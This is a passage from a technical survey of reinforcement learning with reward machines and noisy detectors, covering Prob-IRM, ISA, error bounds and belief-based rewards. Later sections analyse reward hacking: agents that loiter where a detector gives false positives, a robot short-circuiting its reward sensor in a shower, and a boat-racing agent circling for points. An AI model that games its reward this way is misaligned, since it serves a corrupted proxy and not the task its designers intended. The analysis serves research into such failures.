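The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the resulting policy succeeds too rarely and lowers it otherwise. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm has $K$ policies, and the agent picks one at random before each episode.

In one experiment, the agent must reach a goal and avoid an object that is in one of two corners. From an adjacent position, the agent detects the object 90% of the time in the bottom-left corner but only 10% of the time in the top-right corner, where the reward is higher. The agent usually passes the bottom-left corner first, because an observation there is more informative, and then chooses a corner. It satisfied the task with probability 0.81, below the required 0.85. In three of the five main experiments, the probability was 0.01 to 0.04 below the requirement.

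The theorem allows for such shortfalls, but its bound on them is loose. After $K$ rounds, the permitted shortfall is at least $2\sqrt{2 \ln 3 / K}$, which is 0.30 for the 100 rounds used in one set of experiments. Reducing this term to 0.01 would take about 88,000 rounds. Simulating the finished policies gives a much more precise estimate.

Choosing a policy at random also weakens the guarantee for any single mission, because the success probability is an average over all the policies. In rare cases, Kalagarla and colleagues saw the agent ignore the object and simply maximise its reward.

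*Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) defines tasks by the agent's belief and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses actions by simulating possible futures. For example, a robot might have to become 95% sure that its ore is gold and then go to the depot. The agent knows its own belief, so it always knows how far such a task has progressed. But completing the task guarantees something about the ore only if the belief is accurate. With an IBU belief, the robot could become 95% sure it has gold by digging repeatedly in the same pyrite cell.

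### A bound for a learned detector

These planners all need the environment's transition and observation probabilities and the true labelling function. A designer who has only a trained policy and a detector can still derive a simple bound. Let $E_t$ be the event that the detector gives the wrong label at step $t$, and suppose that $\Pr(E_t) \leq \varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. Then

$$\Pr(\text{every label is right}) = 1 - \Pr(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_H) \geq 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(E_t) \geq 1 - \varepsilon H.$$

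The first inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This is true no matter how the errors are correlated, so the bound also covers persistent mistakes. If the estimated trace satisfies the task with probability at least $p$, the true trace satisfies it with probability at least $p - \varepsilon H$.

For episodes of 200 steps, the results are:

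| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed probability that the whole trace is right | Actual probability if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | no guarantee | 0.13 |

A detector that is right 99% of the time therefore guarantees nothing over 200 steps, and independent errors would barely help.

The bound is pessimistic because it counts every wrong label as a failure. In Nodari and Cerutti's CookieWorld test, agents succeeded in 98.3% of episodes with 1% noise, but the bound for a typical 36-step episode is 64%. A designer can tighten the bound by counting only errors that would send the machine from its true current state to a wrong one. If no such error occurs, the estimated RM state stays correct. In the coffee task, false detections of coffee after the agent already has it would no longer count.

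**The error rate must hold in the situations that the trained policy visits.** In Gold Mining, rounding gives a wrong label only when the robot digs in one pyrite cell. If the robot's position and action were uniformly random, this would happen in 1 of 80 steps, an error rate of 1.25%. The trained Naive robot typically digs there in every episode. If its episodes last ten steps, the error rate is 10% and $1 - \varepsilon H$ is 0, which is correct because every such delivery is worthless. Training can draw a policy towards a detector's errors, so a low error rate on random behaviour is not enough. If no situation is more than $C$ times as common under the trained policy as in the test data, the bound becomes $1 - C\varepsilon H$. In this example $C$ is at least 8, the ratio of the two error rates.

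An agent with a calibrated belief does not need a correct label at every step. When a calibrated agent assigns success a probability of 0.95, for example, it has succeeded in 95% of those cases. If it stops only when its belief in $u_A$ is at least 0.95, at least 95% of the episodes in which it stops are successes, however long they are. The calibration also has to be checked on the trained policy's own episodes.

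Testing whole episodes is often easier than measuring $\varepsilon$. To show with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001, a tester needs about 3,000 independent labelled steps without an error, and steps from the same episode are not independent. If the trained policy completes 300 independent episodes without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time under the test conditions. This test only requires knowing whether each episode truly succeeded.

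## Can a reward machine be learned from noisy labels?

In most work so far, a designer writes the reward machine by hand. An agent can also learn the machine from its own episodes, and several methods do this reliably when the labels are correct. Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, learns reward machines from noisy labels. On short tasks, its machines work about as well as handwritten ones, but the agent must find out how each episode truly ended.

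### Learning from clean traces

Prob-IRM builds on ISA, a method that Daniel Furelos-Blanco and co-authors published in 2021. ISA sorts traces by outcome. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in failure that the agent can't undo, and an incomplete trace ends in neither. A machine explains a goal trace if it ends in the accepting state $u_A$, a dead-end trace if it ends in the rejecting state $u_R$, and an incomplete trace if it ends in any other state.

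The agent starts with a machine that never leaves its initial state. It acts, records traces and checks whether the machine explains each one. When it finds a counterexample, it searches for the machine with the fewest states that explains every trace so far. Preferring small machines makes the result apply to new episodes, because a large machine could store each trace as a separate branch. With correct labels, ISA provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps.

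One false label can make this search impossible. Suppose the agent completes the coffee task but its sensor misses the coffee, so it stores {office} as a goal trace. If it has also gone to the office without coffee and stored {office} as an incomplete trace, no machine can fit both examples, because it would have to both accept and not accept the same trace.

Other errors lead to a wrong machine. Suppose the agent passes location A, falsely detects coffee and enters the office, and the episode continues. The incomplete trace {A}, {coffee}, {office} doesn't contradict the goal trace {coffee}, {office}, so a learner that has to explain both may conclude that bringing coffee to the office doesn't achieve the goal if the agent visited A first.

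Verginis and co-authors keep a learner of this kind and correct the labels it receives. Prob-IRM instead learns from the noisy labels, using a modified learner that can ignore a trace but incurs a penalty for doing so.

### From a noisy trace to definite ones

A noisy trace gives a probability for each proposition at each step, but the search for a machine needs definite labels. Prob-IRM gets them by sampling each proposition as true or false according to its probability. It repeats this ten times for each noisy trace, then removes empty labels and consecutive repeats.

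*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, the 2024 version of the work, gives this example of a successful episode:

| Step | Probability of coffee | Probability of office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

About 85% of samples from this trace reduce to {coffee}, {office}. Nearly 10% reduce to {coffee} alone, because the draw at step 5 misses the office, and fewer than 1% reduce to {office} alone. All these samples count as goal traces, so the learner gets mostly correct examples and a few wrong ones.

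Parac and colleagues considered keeping only the most likely version of each trace and weighting it by its overall certainty, but rejected this because the learner would never receive any other version. They also add incomplete traces by cutting the ends off goal and dead-end traces. For example, from {coffee}, {office}, the learner gets {coffee} as an example that the machine should not yet accept.

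### Paying to ignore a trace

Each distinct trace carries a penalty, which is the cost of leaving it unexplained:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n_c}\,\big(k_{\text{noisy}} + 0.25\,k_{\text{RM}}\big).$$

Here $k_{\text{noisy}}$ is how many times the trace was sampled, and $k_{\text{RM}}$ is how many times it came from the current machine, as explained below. Dividing by $n_c$, the number of examples with the same outcome, stops a common outcome from dominating. In the coffee task without this correction, the first machine captured only the need to avoid decorations, because an untrained agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee. Prob-IRM scales the penalties to a fixed total, 3,200 in the main experiments, and discards any example whose penalty is below 2.

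The search itself uses ILASP, a program for inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that explain examples. The rules here describe a machine's arrows and the conditions on them. ILASP looks for the set of rules with the lowest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{length of the rules} + \text{penalties of unexplained examples}.$$

In Parac and colleagues' smallest illustration, one rule of length 2 explains two examples. If both examples are certain, the rule is the best answer and scores 2. If each example has a penalty of only 1 for being left unexplained, the best answer is no rule, which scores 1 because one example needs no rule and ignoring the other adds a penalty of 1.

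The coffee task works the same way with more examples. Count 2 for each arrow and 1 for each condition on it, as Parac and colleagues do when they test this trade-off, and suppose that sampling has produced these traces:

| Trace | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | goal | 50 |
| {office} | incomplete | 20 |
| {mail}, {office} | incomplete | 20 |
| {coffee}, {mail} | incomplete | 20 |
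| {office} (the sensor missed the coffee) | goal | 3 |

Three candidate machines then score as follows:

| Machine | Length | Unexplained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 0 | 53 | 53 |
| Accept at the office | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Coffee first, then accept at the office | 6 | 3 | 9 |

ISA would find no machine here because two of the traces contradict each other. Prob-IRM incurs a penalty of 3 for ignoring the false trace and learns the correct machine.

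The total penalty has to be large enough to justify adding arrows. If all five penalties were 20 times smaller, the machine with no arrows would have the best score, 2.65. Parac and colleagues saw this in the coffee and mail delivery task, where totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals worked better on average but gave more variable results, possibly because a high total also justifies adding arrows that fit noise.

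Adding states one at a time, as ISA does, would fail under this scoring because a small machine can always count as a solution, even if it doesn't fit all the data. Prob-IRM therefore allows ten states from the start and uses the length term to keep the machine small.

### Examples from the current machine

A trained policy takes nearly the same route in every episode. Other valid routes become so rare in its traces that the learner could treat them as noise. ISA doesn't have this problem because it must fit every trace, however rare.

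To counter this, Prob-IRM generates traces from the machine in use. It lists every path from the initial state to a terminal state, takes every subsequence of each path, and records where the machine ends up. For example, a path that needs coffee and then the office gives the goal trace {coffee}, {office}, and two incomplete traces, {coffee} alone and {office} alone. In a task with moving coloured balls and sensors at 80% confidence, adding these examples sped up learning substantially.

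A wrong machine also generates wrong examples, which then count as evidence for it. The weight of 0.25 limits this effect, and real traces can outweigh the generated ones if the agent collects enough of them.

### Deciding when to relearn

With noisy labels, a single surprising trace no longer shows that the machine is wrong, so Prob-IRM measures how well the agent's belief over RM states agrees with the true outcome. At the end of each episode, it treats the belief in $u_A$, the belief in $u_R$ and the total belief in all other states as the probabilities of three possible outcomes. If $q$ is the probability of the outcome that occurred, the error is the cross-entropy, $-\ln q$. The agent runs ILASP again if the average error since the last relearning exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical $q$ of about 0.55.

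A correct machine can also exceed this threshold. Suppose success depends on one detection that is right 80% of the time. The belief gives the true outcome 0.8 in four episodes out of five and 0.2 in the fifth, so the average error is

$$0.8 \times 0.22 + 0.2 \times 1.61 \approx 0.50.$$

If success depends on two such detections, the average is about 0.65, and the agent relearns although nothing is wrong with its machine.

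Two safeguards make these false alarms less harmful. The agent waits a minimum number of episodes before relearning the machine again, and it adopts a new machine only if that machine scores better than the old one on the stored examples. The safeguards help because the agent must train its policy from scratch each time it adopts a new machine. With them, thresholds from 0 to 2 gave similar results in the coffee-and-mail task.

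### What the agent must know for certain

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could supply this information. In Gold Mining, the supervisor would be someone at the depot who always recognises real gold.

The method relies heavily on this assumption. It uses the outcome of an episode to classify a sampled trace as a goal, dead-end or incomplete trace, and the agent also checks its machine against that outcome. Noise can therefore corrupt the record of events during an episode, but not the outcome. Because the learner can ignore examples, it might also cope with a few wrong outcomes, but the experiments don't test this.

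The other assumptions are milder. Each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor, as in IBU. The reward is 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise, so the learner only has to find the machine's structure. The designer also supplies the list of propositions and a detector for each.

### How well the learned machines work

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three OfficeWorld tasks, each on five sets of ten random maps, and on three tasks in WaterWorld, which has moving balls. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event is noisy, or both the coffee and mail sensors when either event can come first. Sensor confidence is set to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8 for these events. At 0.8, the coffee sensor gives a little over two false alarms in a 500-step episode if the agent spreads its time evenly over the grid.

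| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | succeeds at every noise level | good without noise, much worse with it |
| Coffee and mail, then office | succeeds at every noise level | good without noise, worse still with it |
| Visit A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, drops at 0.8 | good without noise, doesn't converge with it |
| Red, green, blue | succeeds at every noise level | good without noise, much worse with it |
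| Red before green, blue at any time | succeeds at every noise level | worse with noise |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds at every noise level | fails even without noise |

An agent with a handwritten machine and the same kind of belief did about as well as Prob-IRM in most of these tests, and usually learned faster because it didn't have to find the machine first. Recurrent PPO solved only the two easier WaterWorld tasks, and it learned them slowly. The drop at 0.8 in the four-location task came from one particularly difficult set of maps.

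ISA's failure in the last row was a timeout unrelated to noise. It happened because Parac and colleagues collect many episodes in parallel and then give ISA all the counterexamples at once. The original ISA adds them one by one.

ISA also differs from Prob-IRM in two ways. It has to explain every trace, and it treats the sensor's output as fact when tracking its progress. The comparison with fixed cut-offs in the coffee task helps to separate the effects of these differences. The cut-off of 0.7, which worked well there, accepts every firing and so gives the agent the same labels that ISA would get. The 2024 paper attributes this success to the cut-off recognising every proposition correctly, but one firing in five is still false. A better explanation is that the learner could ignore the traces that those firings spoiled. Most of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA in this task therefore probably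 comes from the penalties rather than the belief, although no experiment compares the two directly.

### Longer tasks and trained detectors

Parac and colleagues also varied how many locations the agent had to visit in order, with sensors at 80% confidence. Agents did well with up to three locations, less well with four and very badly with five. They explain that error-free goal traces become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If sampling keeps each required detection with probability 0.8, it keeps all of them in 51% of samples for three locations, 41% for four and 33% for five.

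These percentages fall gradually, while performance collapses between four and five locations. The search also gets harder with every state, and five locations need seven states, counting the two terminal ones. The 2024 paper already listed machines with more than seven states as future work. Without results for a handwritten machine at each length, it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from learning the machine and how much from following it.

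The test with trained linear classifiers had more realistic errors, since accuracy differed between propositions and any of them could be falsely detected or missed. Over ten runs, the F1 scores were:

| Proposition | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Coffee | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Locations A to D | 0.60 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Office | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
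| Decorations | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

In the coffee task, Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but neither reached the best possible performance. The main obstacle was therefore unreliable detection rather than learning the machine, since even the right machine doesn't help much if the agent often can't tell where the office or the decorations are.

### The cost of the search

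ILASP's share of the total running time depends on the task and the noise. The table gives the average share, with the highest in brackets:

| Task | No noise | 90% confidence | 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | 0.02% (0.05%) | 0.2% (1%) | 0.3% (1%) |
| Visit A, B, C, D | 0.2% (0.3%) | 1.8% (8.5%) | 27% (75%) |
| Red before green, blue at any time | 1.4% (2.4%) | 0.5% (1.3%) | 0.6% (2.2%) |
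| Red, green, blue, cyan | 3.9% (14%) | 3.0% (15%) | 5.8% (31%) |

Noise makes the search much slower only in the four-location task. The search takes long because stored examples accumulate during training and because ILASP guarantees the best possible score, raising a limit on the score until it finds a solution. The penalty total of 3,200 is a compromise to contain search time, which is limited to 60 minutes per search.

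### Where the method can go wrong

Prob-IRM tracks progress with IBU and so inherits its double counting. Two further problems concern the learning itself.

The learner can leave out a step that the environment enforces. Suppose the agent can reach the office only by passing through the coffee location. Every trace that contains *office* then has *coffee* before it, and the shortest machine consistent with these traces accepts at the office without requiring coffee. This machine gives the right reward in that building, but it doesn't divide the task into useful stages, and it would be wrong in a building with another route to the office. Noise can help, because a false detection of the office before the coffee shows the learner that the office alone isn't enough. ISA has the same weakness. Hosein Hasanbeig and co-authors address it by generating traces, up to a chosen length, that the machine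 would accept but the environment can't produce.

The learner may also switch back and forth forever, even with perfect labels. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B, each arrow costs 6, and the penalties add up to 10. As the agent's habits change, so does the share of traces that end at each place:

| Penalty for A traces | Penalty for B traces | Score, A only | Score, B only | Score, both |
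|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The correct machine, with both arrows, never has the best score. A machine with no arrows always scores 10, so it ties for the best score in the second row. The first few switches need only two new traces each, but the number grows because the old traces still count. By the hundredth round of learning, a switch needs about 500 million new traces. The problem is also less likely at the settings in the main experiments. With a total of 3,200, an arrow that adds 3 to the score is worth including for a route that accounts for about a thousandth of the total weight. Infinite penalties would prevent the switching, but they would turn Prob-IRM back into ISA.

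### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Parac and colleagues' 2024 version stored its value estimates in a table, and they tested it only in OfficeWorld. The 2026 version uses PPO, which made it possible to test in WaterWorld. It also adds the examples from the current machine and requires a new machine to score better than the old one. The 2024 paper prints the relearning test the wrong way round, so that a good fit would trigger relearning, and the 2026 version corrects this.

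The earlier experiments included a noisier sensor that was right only half the times it fired (0.5). With this sensor, many agents in the coffee-and-mail task replaced their machine near the end of training and had no time to learn a new policy. In the four-location task, agents fell short of the handwritten machine at both 0.8 and 0.5. Agents also relearned their machines more often as noise increased, but in the 2026 experiments they relearned about equally often at every noise level. Parac and colleagues attribute this to collecting more traces before each check. The 2026 experiments don't go below 0.8, so they don't show whether the changes would help with the noisier sensor.

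### When the labels are right but the environment is hidden

Prob-IRM's agent sees the environment's state but gets unreliable labels. Other researchers have studied how to learn machines when the labels are reliable but much of the environment is hidden. In *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025) show why the smallest machine that predicts the rewards isn't enough in this setting.

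In their example, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It sees only which area it is in. The smallest reward machine has two states, one for before the agent has visited the toilet and one for after, since the reward depends on nothing else. But the agent also has to remember whether it has the key, because going up from the corridor leads into the locked room only if it does. The one-state machine for the cookie domain has the same shortcoming.

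Toro Icarte and co-authors look for a single machine that covers both kinds of memory. Wu and colleagues instead learn a reward machine, which predicts rewards, and a transition machine of the same form, which predicts the next observation. In the example, the transition machine needs two states, one for before the key and one for after. The policy takes the observation and the states of both machines as input.

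The learning algorithm first builds a tree with a separate state for every sequence of labels in the data. It then merges pairs of states, unless the same observation and action led to different results in the two states or in any others that the merge would force together. The algorithm provably finds the smallest correct machine if the data cover every state and transition and contain enough evidence to tell any two different states apart.

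It was much faster than two earlier methods, one based on integer programming and one on hidden Markov models:

| Grid | Wu and colleagues | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 104 seconds |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 seconds | about 5,500 seconds | over 6,000 seconds |
| 5 × 5 | 56 seconds | timed out | timed out |

In a 25 × 25 grid, Wu and colleagues' method needed about seven minutes and 1,000 traces to find a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Q-learning with both machines then reached the optimal policy. The method learns the transition machine first and adds its state to each observation before learning the reward machine. Without this step, the reward machine also had to account for the hidden movement rules and grew to 218 states.

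The method can't handle a false label. If the sensor misses the key once, the data show the agent entering the locked room without a key, while other traces show it staying in the corridor. A deterministic machine can't reproduce both results from the same state, and the algorithm has no penalty that would let it ignore one of them. Wu and colleagues also restrict the method to environments where each action has a fixed result. The traffic light example has hidden facts, an unreliable detector and a light that changes at random, so neither this method nor Prob-IRM could learn its machine in its current form.

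### Learning without any labels

An agent can avoid noisy labels by learning without a detector, but it then needs other information. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer both the machine and the labelling function from the behaviour of an expert who already performs the task optimally, in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. The learner sees no labels or rewards, but it knows the environment's transition probabilities, the exact states the expert passes through, and how likely the expert is to take each action after each history.

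If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different RM states. For example, if a miner heads for the depot after visiting one cell but keeps searching after visiting another, a learner can infer that the two cells have different labels, even if it can't tell gold from pyrite. The algorithm collects such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find a machine and a labelling under which the two histories in every pair lead to different states.

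Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no further evidence, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of RM states. For OfficeWorld, with 108 cells and at most four RM states, this bound is 1,728 steps. Listing every history of that length is infeasible, so they also developed a version that requests extensions of selected trajectories.

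## What happens when the reward is computed from the same faulty detector?

In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the agent could be wrong about its progress, but its training rewards always reflected what it had actually done. Outside a simulator, true rewards may not be available. The designer then has to run the reward machine on the detector's labels and train the agent on the resulting rewards.

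Learning is easier in one respect when the same estimated RM state determines both the policy's input and the reward, because the agent is never wrong about the state that its rewards depend on. But the agent is then learning a different task, in which a false detection gets the same reward as a real event.

| | True rewards in training | Rewards from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | the agent's estimate of its progress | that estimate and the reward itself |
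| Reward for delivering pyrite that the detector accepts as gold | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of more training | can correct the behaviour, if the policy can tell the two cases apart | favours whatever triggers false positives |

### When a false alarm earns more than the task

Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the agent's detector reports a delivery. A real delivery takes 21 actions, and the detector always recognises it. In the starting cell, the detector also falsely reports a delivery with probability $q$ each time the agent waits. It makes no other mistakes.

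With $\gamma = 0.99$, setting off for the real delivery is worth $v = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. If the agent could wait only once, with the episode ending either way, it would prefer to wait when $q$ exceeded 0.82. If it can wait as often as it likes and the errors are independent, waiting once more is better than leaving when

$$q + (1 - q)\,\gamma v > v, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{v(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma v} \approx 0.043.$$

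An error rate of 4.3% in one cell is therefore enough to make the best policy stand still. The rate is lower when the real event is farther away:

| Extra steps to the real event | Error rate at which the policy switches, one try | Error rate at which the policy switches, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 16% |
| 20 | 82% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 61% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

A persistent error is worse because if the detector fires every time in that cell, $q$ is 1 there, and the agent prefers the cell no matter how accurate the detector is elsewhere. Missed detections also make the false alarm more attractive. If the agent had one try at either option and the detector recognised only half of real deliveries, the 82% in the table would fall to 41%.

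If the detector made mistakes at the same rate in every cell, the agent would have no reason to wait. Each step of the walk would have the same chance of a false alarm as a step spent waiting, and the walk would end in a real delivery. The incentive to wait therefore comes from differences in the error rate between cells, which can't be seen from an average error rate. With true rewards, waiting earns nothing at any value of $q$.

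### Reward from a belief

In Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues train the policy on a reward computed from the agent's belief over RM states. At each step, the method averages the machine's reward over every RM state the agent might be in and every label that might be true:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \sum_{u, \sigma} \tilde{u}_t(u)\, P(\sigma)\, \delta_r(u, \sigma).$$

Since the only rewards are 1 for success and −1 for failure, Parac and colleagues prove that the formula reduces to changes in the belief at the accepting state $u_A$ and the rejecting state $u_R$:

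$$\tilde{r}_t = \big[\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde{u}_t(u_A)\big] - \big[\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde{u}_t(u_R)\big].$$

No arrow leaves a terminal state, so any probability that enters $u_A$ stays there. The increase in $\tilde{u}(u_A)$ therefore equals the probability that the machine has just entered $u_A$. If an agent is 65% sure that it has coffee and enters an office that it recognises with certainty, it gets a reward of 0.65.

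Over an episode, without discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure (if both start at 0). If the belief were calibrated, the average of this sum would equal the true average return, and training would favour the same policies as it would with the true rewards. But Prob-IRM uses IBU, so the agent keeps the reward even if later evidence shows that a delivery was false. Digging repeatedly in one pyrite cell would also raise the reward for the delivery that follows.

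An episode ends when the environment ends it, when it reaches the step limit, or when the combined belief in $u_A$ and $u_R$ reaches 0.5.

### When every sensor is noisy

Besides their main tests, Parac and colleagues ran the coffee task with noise in the coffee, office and decoration sensors at once. They included an agent with a correct, handwritten machine as an upper bound on performance, but Prob-IRM outperformed it.

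The paper explains that when both the coffee and office sensors are noisy, some probability can wrongly move towards $u_A$ at every step, which can end a long episode too early. At 80% confidence, for example, a false coffee alarm moves 0.8 of the belief to $u_1$, and a later false office alarm moves 0.8 of that to $u_A$. The belief in success is then 0.64, so the episode ends and the agent receives a reward of about 0.64 without delivering anything. If an agent wanders for 500 steps without finding coffee or the office, the chance of these two false alarms occurring in that order is a little under one half, assuming independent errors and ignoring the decorations.

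According to Parac and colleagues, the learned machine lets probability build up in $u_A$ more slowly, which prevents many of the false endings and makes the policy easier to learn. It probably learned to do this from the true outcomes. When an episode ends only because of the agent's belief, Prob-IRM stores its trace as incomplete, giving the learner an example the machine should not accept. Each such ending also adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the error that triggers relearning, and the threshold for the average is 0.6. The handwritten machine describes the task correctly but cannot adapt to the sensors.

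False decoration alarms may matter too. At 80% confidence, a single false alarm moves 0.8 of the remaining belief to $u_R$ and ends the episode, but the published explanation covers only $u_A$. Parac and colleagues also don't say whether the returns they plot come from true rewards or from beliefs, which makes the size of the advantage harder to interpret. Each simulated sensor has the same error rates everywhere, so the experiment tests how errors accumulate but not whether a policy would seek out a place where the detector is wrong.

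### What reward shaping protects

Prob-IRM also adds shaping rewards based on the belief. The potential $\Phi(u)$ of an RM state is the number of states in the machine minus the number of arrows on the shortest path to $u_A$. The potential of a belief is the average,

$$\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}) = \sum_u \tilde{u}(u)\,\Phi(u),$$

and the addition at each step is $\gamma\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_{t+1}) - \tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_t)$.

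Parac and colleagues' example uses the four-state coffee machine with a direct arrow from $u_0$ to $u_A$. The potentials are therefore 3 for $u_0$, 3 for $u_1$ and 4 for $u_A$. If the agent is certain of $u_0$ and its belief then moves to 0.5 for $u_1$ and 0.5 for $u_A$, the addition with $\gamma = 0.9$ is

$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4) - 3 = 0.15.$$

Staying in $u_0$ and moving to $u_1$ with certainty would both give −0.3, because the direct arrow makes the two states equally close to $u_A$. So with this version of the reward machine, shaping gives no credit for fetching the coffee.

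Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_{t+1}) - \tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_t)\big] = \gamma^T\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_T) - \tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_0).$$

The policy does not affect the starting belief. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, the total shaping reward is the same for every policy, so shaping cannot change which policy is best, even if the beliefs are completely wrong. A designer who has true rewards can therefore use a faulty detector for shaping, though its errors may slow learning.

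Parac and colleagues' formula gives $u_A$ a potential of 4, so part of the sum remains unless the software resets that potential when the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode that ends after 50 steps with probability 1 on $u_A$ would keep a bonus of about 2.4, whether the success was real or false. An episode that runs for 500 steps without progress would keep 0.02.

Shaping does not protect against a wrong reward at the end of the task. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for a delivery that never happened, no later term cancels it, and the ranking of policies changes.

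### Corrupted reward channels

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this problem without reward machines. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes, $C_s(R(s))$. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In another, which Amodei and Clark described in 2016, a boat-racing program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets while losing every race.

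An agent provably can't solve the problem without some assumption about the corruption. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy for that environment. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards over $t$ steps therefore add up to $t$ across the pair, so doing well in one environment means doing badly in the other. For example, a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes can't rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

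Likewise, a mining robot whose only information about its ore comes from its detector can't tell whether the false reports of gold come from the pyrite cell or from the rightmost column.

Everitt and colleagues then assume that a known set of states is free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even with these assumptions and in otherwise easy environments, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to allow for corruption can have close to the maximum regret. They reject the assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all their examples violate it. A detector that is right 99% of the time also violates it, because a delivery it wrongly accepts earns a reward of 1 instead of 0.

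### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

The best direct comparison comes from rewards based on vision-language models. These models can score how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring their similarity. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that agents trained with such scores often did worse than agents whose only extra rewards were for exploring. The agents were tested in a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a grid world with long sequences of instructions.

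One experiment compared a simulated reward model that gave false positives with one that gave false negatives. The false positives reduced the final training score more. The agents also received a true reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so false positives did harm even when added to a correct reward.

The theoretical argument treats the extra reward as an estimate of the agent's future reward. An existing bound on how far a policy falls short of the optimum is tighter when this estimate is never too high. False negatives keep the estimate low, so the tighter bound still holds, but a single overestimate can violate its condition. The experiment is stronger evidence than this argument, because the bound is only an upper limit on the shortfall, and raising it allows worse performance without proving that it will occur.

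Huang and colleagues also tested where the false positives come from, and found that the models gave high scores to behaviour that did only the first part of an instruction or did the parts in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents often settled on the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction. A reward machine with correct labels would prevent some of these errors because it checks the order of events itself. It would not prevent mistakes about a single event, such as confusing a red pill with a blue one.

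A false positive can give an agent a reason to return to where it occurred, because the agent was rewarded there. False negatives can still stop an agent from learning, but the agent has no incentive to repeat them because a missed event earns no reward.

### Training on a learned labelling function

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained agents entirely on rewards from a learned detector. They first trained a neural network to predict the propositions from a fixed set of labelled episodes. They then ran a handwritten reward machine on the network's predictions, as in the Naive method, to compute both the RM state and the reward. The agent never received a true label or reward during reinforcement learning, but the researchers measured its true return afterwards.

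GeoGrid is an eight-by-eight grid with six coloured shapes, for which they collected 5,000 episodes of random behaviour. DrawerWorld has a simulated robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes, and they recorded 350 episodes by controlling the robot by hand. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same data to predict each task's reward directly from the history, without a reward machine. The table gives average true returns for five of the seven tasks:

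| Task | Best episode in the training data | Learned labels and reward machine | Directly predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The same sequence, repeated | 3 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Red, blue, then green object, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

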